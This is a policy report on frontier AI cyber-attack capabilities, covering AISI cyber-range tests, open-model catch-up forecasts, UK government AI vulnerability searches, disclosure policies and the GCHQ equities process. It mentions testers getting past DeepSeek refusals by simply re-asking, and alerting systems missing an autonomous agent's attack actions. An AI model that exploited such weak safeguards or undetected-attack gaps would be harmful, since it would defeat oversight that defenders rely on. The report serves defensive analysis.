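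Under OpenAI's definition, a model can be rated Critical either for finding and exploiting zero-days in real systems or for carrying out complete attacks. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy can count only as evidence of complete attacks, and that evidence is limited because the models started inside the network and met no human resistance.

A hospital's security manager can learn something from Zero Energy about what could happen after an intruder gets in, but it is little help to an agency estimating how many urgent software updates to prepare for next year. In April AISI said it would also track how well AI finds flaws in real systems, which would be more useful for that estimate.

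### How soon others will have these abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict models that run on their own computers, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download, alter and run it privately. Its safeguards are often easy to remove. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

AISI compared the open models V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 with older closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. For open models released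 between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has many more of them. But a real attack is more like a cyber range test, where the gap was wider. If the short tasks don't predict performance on long attacks well, the four-month estimate is probably too pessimistic.

In his December post, Haigh put the gap at four to six months and predicted that open models would probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Other estimates of the gap also point to 2027. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, AISI's published range gives January to April, and the wider gap of 2025 gives March to July.

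Haigh's forecast depends on open models continuing to catch up after sudden improvements. AISI measured the gap using open models that roughly matched the best closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, and it warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new open model, and found that it still trailed the leading American closed models. By AISI's estimate, an open model should catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, so testing the best open model at the end of the year would be a good check on the forecast.

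### The NCSC's forecasts and its December advice

The NCSC publishes its own forecasts of how attackers will use AI. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* examines current trends and looks ahead to 2028. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into computer systems. It also said that keeping up with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade. AISI's measurements of open models fit the first judgement, since each new open model makes better tools available to people no developer has approved.

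In December Haigh went further than AISI, writing that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Zero Energy alone does not support this claim. He also relied on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, and outsiders cannot check how weak those are. He added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

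His advice to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date is easy to justify. Until April 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones, and later that year two models repeatedly solved a much harder range. An organisation that accepted an old weakness because few attackers had the skill to exploit it should reconsider that decision, even if Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended.

The case for detection and response is less direct. Haigh told organisations to monitor their systems continuously and to be ready to isolate and recover any that an attacker reaches. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so its results cannot show that monitoring works. Irregular's results on evasion suggest that monitoring would help, and a median attack of 15.4 hours would leave defenders some time, but the fastest run was short enough to start after staff went home and finish before midnight. According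 to Diario TI, Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this only helps if defenders react in time.

He also advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there. The models in Zero Energy began inside the network, so the test did not measure how well doing so would keep them out. But it showed that strong internal protections may fail once an attacker is in, which makes the outer defences more important.

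Zero Energy is the weakest evidence for the advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours, because AISI did not compare patched and unpatched versions of the network. The better argument is how quickly models can turn published flaws into exploits. Help Net Security's summary suggests that the deadline applies to every vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine and Diario TI link it to systems that must stay on the internet, which is more realistic. Many organisations will struggle even with that, given the slow patching in ENISA's survey.

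Haigh also recommended protected administrator accounts, tested backups, practice at responding to incidents, and passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a device. Old internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor should go offline, and until then their owners should assume an attacker may already be inside. Zero Energy had a dedicated computer for administrators and was still compromised, so an organisation should not assume one or two of these measures will be enough.

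Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new. Most of the advice would have been sensible even if AISI had never built Zero Energy. The results mainly help a security manager argue for doing this year what the organisation had planned to do in three years.

### No comparable results from ENISA

ENISA's work with Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and Mistral's models was public by October, but the announcements did not include the tasks, the number of attempts, the budgets or any scores. Without these details, nobody can compare its findings with AISI's or judge whether its tests were hard enough to distinguish the models.

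ENISA could publish something similar without spending five months building a range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made ranges, hosted by the company, as well as custom ones. A developer might buy the same ready-made range and train its models on it, and ENISA could then mistake the effects of that training for general ability. ENISA could reduce that risk by ordering a private version or asking to use one of AISI's ranges.

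## Using frontier models to search government systems for flaws

By mid-June 2026, teams in nine British government organisations had spent a month using AI models to look for vulnerabilities in code that the government had published. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models. The organisers wanted to learn whether models that score well in tests also find flaws in systems that people rely on, something a cyber range can't show.

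### The hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), then a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly in-person hackathons. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with the teams. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, GC3's case study of the project, GC3 gave the teams access to models, let them build their own tools, and each week developed whatever had worked best.

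The case study does not list the models used. One team used Claude, but the case study mentions Mythos and GPT-5.5 only as examples of recent progress, so it is unclear whether anyone used a restricted model. It is therefore also hard to say how the US order of 12 June affected the project. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, raised this question three days after the order but could not answer it.

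The teams searched public repositories, which are online stores of source code that anyone can read. Officials had checked this code before publishing it, so the teams could send it to an AI company with little further review. Using public code avoided most of the problems of showing secret code to an American supplier, but it limited what the models could find. The UK Government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* tells teams to keep passwords, internal network addresses and details of security controls out of public repositories, so the published code contains rather little information about how a service is set up.

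GC3 describes how three of the teams worked. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, and each agent read and challenged the previous agent's work. One agent lowered a flaw's rating after establishing that the service had a backup mechanism. After the agents had finished, a team member checked every line by hand and dealt with the false alarms.

Another team started with ordinary scanning tools, which look for known problems such as passwords left in code. It ranked their output and gave it to a model as a list of leads. The model then read the source code for common weaknesses listed in standard catalogues. Further agents tried to combine separate flaws into an attack route, and a last stage checked whether each finding was valid.

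The third team had audited hundreds of its organisation's services and turned what it had learned into five Claude Skills (reusable instructions for the model) so that different staff could run the same checks on any repository. GC3 has not published separate results for the teams, so outsiders cannot tell which method found the most flaws or raised the fewest false alarms.

### What the teams found

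The 407 findings included critical flaws that could have let an outsider get past a login, see private data or run commands on a government machine. Some findings were new, while others were already known to departments, which had measures in place that limited the danger. GC3 did not say how many findings were in each group or how many turned out to be false, so it would be wrong to treat 407 as a count of new vulnerabilities.

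Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and the high-risk ones that they judged exploitable. GC3 does not claim that they fixed the rest, so Muncaster overstated the fixes in October when he wrote that the government had patched all 407. GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them.

The case study describes in detail one critical flaw in old automation that helped to build and publish the code of an important digital service. An outsider could write a comment on a proposed change to the code, and the automation would run commands hidden in the comment. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered proposed changes but not comments. An attacker might have stolen the automation's keys and used them to tamper with the repository.

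Finding a flaw like this requires following a piece of text through several steps, each of which may look harmless. GC3 says the models could trace problems from one service to another, which traditional scanners cannot do.

### What a finding cost

The £13,000 works out to about £32 for each of the 407 findings, or roughly £1,400 for each of the nine organisations. That is very cheap, but it covers only the charge for tokens, not the salaries of everyone who attended, built the tools, checked the results and repaired the code.

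GC3 has not published the staff hours, but they could add substantially to the cost. If a specialist costs £50 an hour and needed one hour to check each finding, the checking alone would have cost more than £20,000. Checking a serious flaw probably takes longer, and a repair can take days. The cost per useful finding is also higher than the cost per finding. If departments already knew about half of the flaws, for instance, each new one cost £64 in tokens.

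The checkers also have to read the findings they reject. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the software platform GitHub and its owner Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one raw finding in twenty became a report. The government teams filtered their findings differently, so their rate may have been better, but GC3 also warned that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them.

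### AISI searches its own cloud platform

AISI ran a smaller search that was closer to a real attack. For two weeks, its engineers and security staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations (security mistakes in how a system is set up) in the cloud platform its researchers use. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, they searched a staging copy with no real data. The copy had the same weaknesses and defences as the platform, and the staff could let a model attack it without disrupting anyone.

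They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data, and they tried three methods:

- A commercial coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported problems.
- An autonomous agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.
- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand.

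The first method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but it then took the most staff time of the three. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model's ratings indicated, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were design choices that AISI had made on purpose, and others had a safeguard elsewhere that the model had not checked.

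The other two methods found a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could have combined five steps to reach other users' work and data without any action by the victims. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

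The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions, while a more advanced one flagged some of the more aggressive ones, such as repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An organisation can therefore check which of its alarms detect an attack by letting a model attack a copy of its systems.

### How much the choice of model mattered

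GC3 concluded that "the model matters less than how it's used". It said that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when tasks are well designed, and that the best findings still relied heavily on people who could break the problem down and knew the wider context.

The hackathons are weak evidence for this because GC3 did not publish a comparison of different models searching the same code with the same tools, and the teams were learning from one another each week. But according to the case study, AISI's research pointed to the same conclusion, and AISI's cloud exercise partly supports it. Every model AISI tried in that exercise found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones combined several flaws to reach data they should not have seen.

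ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith, of the security company ControlPlane, used Claude Opus and Sonnet to examine 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies. He found leaked credentials or other vulnerabilities in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate had left a working Microsoft credential in public view for 18 months, and ControlPlane said it gave full access to the organisation's files. The Inspectorate replied that it had detected Nesbitt-Smith's activity, fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report and found no data breach.

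Nesbitt-Smith called the problems "daft stuff" that did not take a sophisticated attack to exploit. If the hackathon teams searched any of the same repositories, they missed some flaws or left them unfixed, but neither side has published a list that would show whether the searches overlapped.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Firefox. RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities Mythos Preview helped to find with the 22 Claude Opus had found earlier. This was not a controlled comparison, since the effort behind the two searches may have differed a great deal. Still, Mythos Preview's search was harder if Mozilla had already fixed the flaws Opus found.

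These results can all be right. Experts have been looking for flaws in Firefox for two decades, so the remaining ones are hard to find and a better model makes a big difference. Much government code has probably had far less attention, so any good model will find plenty of simple mistakes in it.

An agency without Mythos or Astra therefore has little reason to wait before searching its own government's code. Criminals can buy ordinary models too, so a department that delays leaves the easiest flaws for them to find. The agency would gain more from a restricted model when examining widely used products or testing whether an intruder could combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. Safeguards on ordinary models may also hinder the second task, because it involves attacking a running system as well as reading code.

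### The people a search needs

An agency needs at least one person who can build the pipeline and decide what each agent should do. It also needs engineers who know the system to check the findings, because a general security expert may not realise that suspicious code is deliberate or that another part of the system makes it harmless. AISI found that its most experienced engineers had to do this checking, and such people are usually busy.

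Someone then has to repair the flaws that the model finds. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations that they need ways to filter out false findings and rank the rest before they can expect to benefit from an AI search. It also advises them to fix the causes behind whole classes of flaws. For example, if a model finds the same mistake in forty services, it may be better to correct the shared template than to patch each service.

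Flaws will probably get harder to fix as the searches move beyond recent public code. The British government estimated that in 2019 it spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT budget on keeping legacy systems running, according to *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, a report by the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog. Few people have the skills to maintain these systems, so a model could find flaws in an old benefits system, for example, much faster than the department could fix them.

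AISI recruits people to test models and has its own software for running agents, so the two weeks it took are a poor guide to how long a typical ministry would need. Britain's central team can help by sharing pipelines, as GC3 did, but it cannot supply every department with engineers who understand that department's code.

### The October programme

GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and closed-source code, which the government has not published. On 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, announced that he would lead the "urgent use" of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, together with the security minister and the cyber minister at the culture department (DCMS). The programme built on two pilots that had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing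 AI risks* (2026).

By December the reported total was higher. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports a DCMS spokesperson's statement that a pilot called Project Dromos had covered 18 departments and that they had fixed all the critical weaknesses. Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*, cites British parliamentary documents for a total of 1,352 vulnerabilities, which two pilots found in 548 code repositories. That is about two and a half per repository. It is unclear from these accounts whether the total includes the hackathons' 407 findings, so adding the two figures could count the same flaws twice.

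The government promised another £24 million to extend AI-powered defences to more systems. At the hackathons' token cost per finding, that would pay for 750,000 findings, far more than departments could check, so most of the money presumably has to go on staff, tools and other defences. The government has not published a breakdown. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the autumn Budget separately funded a £70 million centre at the NCSC to understand and reduce the country's exposure to cyber attacks.

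Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the October announcement for containing few definite commitments. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* she objected mainly to the vague plans for new legal duties. Her criticism applies less to the search programme, which has since received money and published some totals, but these do not show whether government systems are becoming harder to attack. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were signs that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he ordered a review of the government's cyber defences.

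### From 50 days to eight

In his October speech, Narayan also said the government had cut the time to fix weaknesses "from 50 days to just eight". He credited the government's central Vulnerability Monitoring Service, an existing scheme that alerts public bodies to problems in their systems. He then went straight on to the new AI programme, so a listener could easily have thought that frontier models had produced the improvement.

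The Record, a cyber security news site, had reported the same fall by March, before the hackathons' results and before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so neither caused it. The figure covers only critical weaknesses related to domain names, the addresses public bodies use on the internet. The median time to fix other vulnerabilities fell from 53 days to 32, and the backlog of unresolved critical flaws shrank by about three-quarters.

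The slower figure, 32 days, is probably the better guide to how quickly departments will deal with flaws the models find, since most flaws in code have nothing to do with domain names. Even that may be optimistic, because a monitoring service typically reports known problems with known remedies, while an AI search can find new flaws for which someone still has to write a fix.

### No documented equivalent in the EU

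ENISA, CERT-EU and the national cyber agencies of EU countries do not appear to have published an account of a similar search of their own governments' systems, though some may have run one without announcing it. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and Astra were a different kind of work, and ENISA does not run the EU institutions' networks.

CERT-EU, which helps those institutions defend their networks, would be a more natural organiser. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* advises defenders and surveys the tools companies have built, including Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. CERT-EU could start as GC3 did, with code the institutions have already published and models anyone can buy. It would need to borrow engineers from the institutions, but it would not need permission from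 Anthropic or OpenAI to use a restricted model.

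## What happens to a flaw once a model has found it

One of the flaws Claude models have found is in wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. Anthropic lists it as critical. Judging by the flaw's title, an attacker could use it to forge the certificate that proves a server's identity and pose as any server. People do most of the work of removing such a flaw. The model finds it and may suggest a fix, but people have to check the report, pass it on, repair the software and install the new version.

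### From the model's report to an installed patch

The model describes a suspected flaw and often supplies a program that triggers it. Someone then has to reproduce the fault and decide whether it matters. A public agency can take part at this stage by running the model itself, as the British hackathon teams did, or by lending staff to check other people's findings.

The finder next reports the flaw privately to the product's maker. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret for an agreed time so that the maker can repair it. Without the time limit, a maker could leave it unrepaired for years. If the maker does not answer, or if the flaw affects dozens of products, the finder can ask a coordinator to find the right people and agree on a single disclosure date with them. National CSIRTs often act as coordinators, and the NCSC also receives reports and passes them on.

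The maker then publishes a new version, usually with a public notice and a CVE number, a label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. If the flaw is in a library like wolfSSL, a company that builds routers with the library inside has to put the new version into its own product, test it and publish its own update, which the routers' owners then have to install. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the original project has released a fix, and warns that this does not guarantee the fix will be widely installed.

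Agencies can probably help most at the last step, getting the update installed. Anthropic does not know which hospitals own the routers, but a national agency can warn those hospitals and check whether they have updated.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for flaws that their models find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. The old 90-day limit applies to earlier reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no firm deadlines.

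| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI, September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time before publication | 30 days for critical and high flaws, 45 for others | No fixed time; usually waits for the maker's consent |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| If the maker does not reply | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | May publish or inform public bodies |
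| Check before reporting | Generally a human security researcher | A security engineer |

Anthropic's deadlines are targets, and a maker that is making progress can have another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If a patch comes out early, Anthropic tells the public about the flaw then, but it normally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days so that owners can update. It also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and to include a suggested patch where it has one.

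If wolfSSL's developers received a report of a critical flaw on 4 January 2027, they would have until 3 February to fix it, instead of 4 April under the old rule. The argument for the shorter deadline is that secrecy protects people only while nobody else finds the flaw. VulnCheck expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws independently, and worries that attackers will too. The argument against it is that projects would have to meet it with the same number of programmers. If the patch is not ready after 30 days, publication reveals to attackers a flaw that most owners can't yet fix. Choosing between these arguments is hard without knowing how quickly attackers rediscover flaws, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

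OpenAI published the first version of its vulnerability disclosure policy in June 2025 because it expected AI systems to make such rules necessary, as it explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). The policy allows OpenAI to report a flaw to emergency response teams and other official bodies inside and outside the United States, in some circumstances without the maker's consent. OpenAI could therefore tell the NCSC or ENISA about a flaw, but it has not promised to.

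OpenAI's staff also check whether the company uses the affected product. This is sensible, but it gives OpenAI a chance to protect itself before other users, such as hospitals, have heard of the problem. The policy does not create a contract, and OpenAI reserves the right to depart from it.

Project Glasswing's original terms kept members' findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. Since May 2026, members have been free to share findings, tools and code with outsiders, provided they follow responsible disclosure. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had been pressing for this in private.

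Each member decides what to share, so no agency gained a right to the findings. A bank that finds a flaw in its supplier's software may tell the NCSC or ENISA, or only the supplier. It will probably tell an agency only if it trusts that agency with an unpatched flaw.

### More reports than patches

Anthropic's counts for 2 November suggest that findings pile up at two points, the first of which is checking. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through those firms. Some of the difference is duplicates and real bugs that no maintainer is likely to fix. But Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity, and it calls human review the rate-limiting step.

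Maintainers had acknowledged about seven in ten of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 reports but patched only one in eight. The reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, but they were distributed unevenly. Anthropic's public list, which covers only flaws whose details have been released, has 13 CVE numbers for wolfSSL alone.

The patch count makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because some of the reports were recent. Anthropic also added to their work by reporting many findings that duplicated its own earlier ones, so some maintainers presumably read about the same flaw twice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November after discovering the duplicates.

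Commercial software makers publish less about their queues. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, says that makers' security teams and open-source projects have both told it that reports are overwhelming them, though this is a summary of conversations and not a count. Mozilla's Firefox repairs show that a well-staffed maker can cope with at least one large batch of reports.

### How a queue grows

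A project can end up with a long queue even if it is not very slow. If it starts with no backlog, receives 20 valid reports a month and can repair only 12 of the flaws, the queue grows by eight a month.

| After | Flaws in the queue | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 | 2 months |
| 6 months | 48 | 4 months |
| 12 months | 96 | 8 months |

The wait is the length of the queue divided by the 12 repairs a month, which here is two-thirds of the time since the queue began. Reports that arrive after four and a half months will therefore miss a 90-day deadline, and those that arrive after six or seven weeks will miss a 30-day deadline.

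The project could repair the worst flaws first. In Garrity's comparison, maintainers judged about half of the reports to be high or critical. At that rate, the project would receive ten such reports a month and could repair them all promptly, leaving only lesser flaws waiting. Claude's grades put more than nine in ten reports at those levels. If the project relied on those grades, it would have about 18 urgent flaws a month and could repair only 12, so even the urgent queue would grow.

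Clearing the backlog also takes more extra help than stopping its growth. Raising repairs to 20 a month after a year would stop the growth but leave all 96 old flaws in place. Clearing those within six months would take 36 repairs a month, three times the original capacity. Patches suggested by the model could help, though a maintainer still has to check that each one does not break something else.

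Real reports are unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. The rate may fall once a model has found most of the flaws it can in a project, and rise again when a better model comes out. Still, an agency that wants fewer unpatched flaws in widely used software might achieve more by paying for maintainers' time than by running another search.

### The British equities process

Until a flaw is patched, anyone who knows about it may be able to use it, including GCHQ. GCHQ uses a procedure called the Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Britain published the process in November 2018, about a year after the United States published its own, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

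The process begins when an analyst at GCHQ or elsewhere in government finds a flaw. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, wrote that "our default is to tell the vendor and have them fix it". According to Tech Monitor, GCHQ may keep a flaw only if there is a clear and overriding benefit to national security. Three bodies handle the decisions:

1. The Equities Technical Panel consists of specialists from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC.
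2. The GCHQ Equity Board adds representatives of other departments "as required". Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive.
3. The Equities Oversight Committee, with the NCSC's chief executive in the chair, checks that the process works and considers decisions that the board passes up to it.

British officials weigh three things when deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The first is whether there is a workable way to get it fixed, and whether releasing it would itself harm national security. The second is how much intelligence GCHQ could gain and how far that depends on this particular flaw. The third is the danger to Britain and its allies if the flaw stays open, including how likely someone else is to find and exploit it, how much damage this could do, and whether owners can protect themselves without a patch. ITPro's *GCHQ opens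 up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that if GCHQ keeps a flaw, it reviews the decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

AI models ought to change GCHQ's estimate of how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. If a commercial model found it, another user of that model could find it too. Suppose the chance of this is 10 per cent a month. The chance that nobody else finds it within a year is then 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, so somebody else would more likely than not have found it before an annual review. For flaws that models can find, GCHQ would need to review its decisions more often or disclose more of the flaws.

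According to the journalist Townsend, the NCSC says that anything reported to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed". If Anthropic or a Glasswing member reported a flaw to the NCSC, GCHQ therefore could not use that process to keep it secret.

It is less clear what happens when the NCSC finds a flaw by running a model itself. Nobody has reported that flaw to the NCSC, so on an ordinary reading the exemption does not apply. The same uncertainty affects the government's search programme. If a team from another department found a serious flaw in a library used worldwide with NCSC specialists present, the exemption could depend on whether the team had "reported" the flaw or found it jointly with them. The NCSC could settle this by stating publicly that it will disclose every flaw found in such searches.

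### Who checks GCHQ's decisions

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects how British agencies use surveillance powers, oversees the process. It first did so at the request of GCHQ's director. Regulations gave this oversight a statutory basis from 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* contains the most detailed public findings. IPCO's inspectors visited GCHQ twice that year and watched a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept. IPCO also recommended that GCHQ consider how to improve ministers' oversight of the process, and expected GCHQ to send the Foreign Secretary a first annual report.

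The question about combined risk matters more if models can find many flaws. GCHQ might have a good reason to keep each of fifty flaws secret and still leave the country badly exposed, for example if most of them were in products that hospitals use. GCHQ may have dealt with this since 2019, but the chapter on inspections in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) has no section on the Equities Process. The report lists the process among the duties IPCO has taken on without extra funding. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before.

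The watchdog does have some force. In 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to show it documents related to a different set of powers. The commissioner formally requested them under his power to compel disclosure, and the next Foreign Secretary handed them over.

### Does the NCSC have a conflict of interest?

GCHQ benefits when a flaw in a foreign target's software stays open, but it also includes the NCSC, whose job is to get flaws fixed. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed the publication but objected that the decision-makers seem to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. The Accord represents technology companies that want to hear about flaws in their own products, but the published committee membership supports its objection. The NCSC's chief executive, who chairs the final committee, works within GCHQ.

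Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes Levy's reply that separating the NCSC would make things worse. The rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. Its link to the intelligence community also gives the NCSC access to some of the country's best specialists and puts the decisions under an outside inspector.

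There is some evidence that GCHQ and the NCSC disclose some of the flaws they find. Tech Monitor reports that the NCSC was among the top five contributors to Microsoft's bug bounty programme in 2018, and according to Lawfare, it had earlier reported a major flaw to Microsoft. These examples do not show how many flaws GCHQ kept secret.

Levy's argument is convincing for flaws that British spies find, because a separate NCSC might never hear of them. It is much weaker for flaws reported from outside, which Anthropic could just as easily send to an independent agency without anyone in intelligence having to see them. The exemption for reported flaws mostly addresses this worry, since the NCSC promises to disclose them. But a promise of eventual disclosure doesn't settle whether GCHQ may use a flaw in the weeks before it is patched, which could become months because maintainers have long queues.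 A foreign company or government might reasonably want a written promise on this before it shares a large batch of findings.

### ENISA's database and the CVE numbers

ENISA is not part of an intelligence service, so it has no comparable reason to leave a flaw unfixed. Its best-known work on vulnerabilities begins when they become public. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on cyber security, required ENISA to set up the European Vulnerability Database, which opened in May 2025. Anyone can look up a flaw there and see which products it affects, how serious it is, whether attackers are using it and what owners of those products can do about it.

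The database draws heavily on the CVE system. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE with US government money under a contract that almost lapsed in April 2025. If CVE stopped, defenders in different countries could use different names for the same flaw. ENISA has been able to assign CVE numbers since January 2024, and in November 2025 it became a "root", which means it also brings in and supervises other European bodies that assign them.

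ENISA can learn of a flaw early when its finder or the software's maker asks ENISA for a CVE number before publication. But these requests cover individual flaws, and most finders get their numbers elsewhere, so ENISA has no general list of what Claude or Astra has found.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act makes companies report

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to tell the authorities when attackers are using a flaw in their products. According to the European Commission's page on the Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe security incidents follow the same timetable, except that the final report is due within a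 month.

According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations the Act calls stewards, which support open-source projects, will also have to report to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. A volunteer who maintains a library on their own is not a steward.

The manufacturer files its report once, on a platform that ENISA built and runs. Under Article 14 of the Act, the report goes at the same time to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That team passes it to the CSIRTs of the other member states where the product is on sale. A British company that sells in the EU must also report, so ENISA could learn of attacks on a British product before the NCSC does.

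Article 16 lets the national team delay passing the report on in exceptional circumstances. It needs a justified security reason and may wait only as long as strictly necessary, for example while the maker and finder are still handling the flaw under coordinated disclosure. In rarer cases ENISA itself receives only an outline at first. The manufacturer has to indicate one of three grounds:

- Attackers have used the flaw in that member state and, as far as anyone knows, in no other.
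- Sharing the report would harm that state's essential interests.
- Sharing it further would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

The second ground could let a government hold back the report of a flaw for reasons close to those in the British equities process. It applies only to passing on the report, and the maker must still repair the product.

ComplexDiscovery reports that when the platform launched, companies had to fill in each report by hand because other software could not send reports to it automatically. If the platform was down, they had to wait. ComplexDiscovery also reads the Act as allowing fines only from 11 December 2027, so for more than a year a company that ignores the duty to report may face little penalty.

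ENISA will learn very little from the Act about what AI models find. A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, as the law firm Freshfields explains. If Anthropic's researchers build a working exploit on their own machines, the maker of the flawed product does not have to report it. Most of the findings that Anthropic has sent to maintainers would probably fall outside the reporting duty. The Act also allows voluntary reports of other flaws, but the reporting platform did not accept them at launch.

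### The danger of keeping a list

A collection of unpatched flaws is worth stealing, and a government agency may not be able to keep it safe. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used exploits taken from the US National Security Agency and disrupted hospitals across England, even though Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the attack another example of why government stockpiles are a problem, according to Tech Monitor.

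In 2023, IPCO asked GCHQ and MI5 to check their laptops, tablets and memory sticks. Both were missing a considerable number of devices that might have held material classified up to top secret. Most were encrypted or needed a PIN, and IPCO did not link any of the missing devices to software flaws. Both agencies have since tightened their record-keeping.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency is responsible for protecting what companies submit to its platform. The platform should hold far fewer flaws than Anthropic does. At least one attacker already knows each of the exploited flaws, but a thief could pass them to many more attackers. The Act reduces this risk a little, because the notification due after 72 hours has to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. The fuller description comes after a fix is available.

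Anthropic probably holds the largest publicly known collection of these flaws, with thousands confirmed or suspected and instructions for reproducing many of them. If it gave the NCSC or ENISA a full copy, a thief could steal the collection from there too. For many purposes, an agency would not need the full copy. It could plan for a wave of urgent updates if it knew the affected products, the severity and the expected dates. It would need the technical details to check a finding, coordinate a repair or advise owners on protecting themselves without a patch. It could request those details one flaw at a time and delete them once owners had installed the fix.

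## Keeping tests and tested models contained

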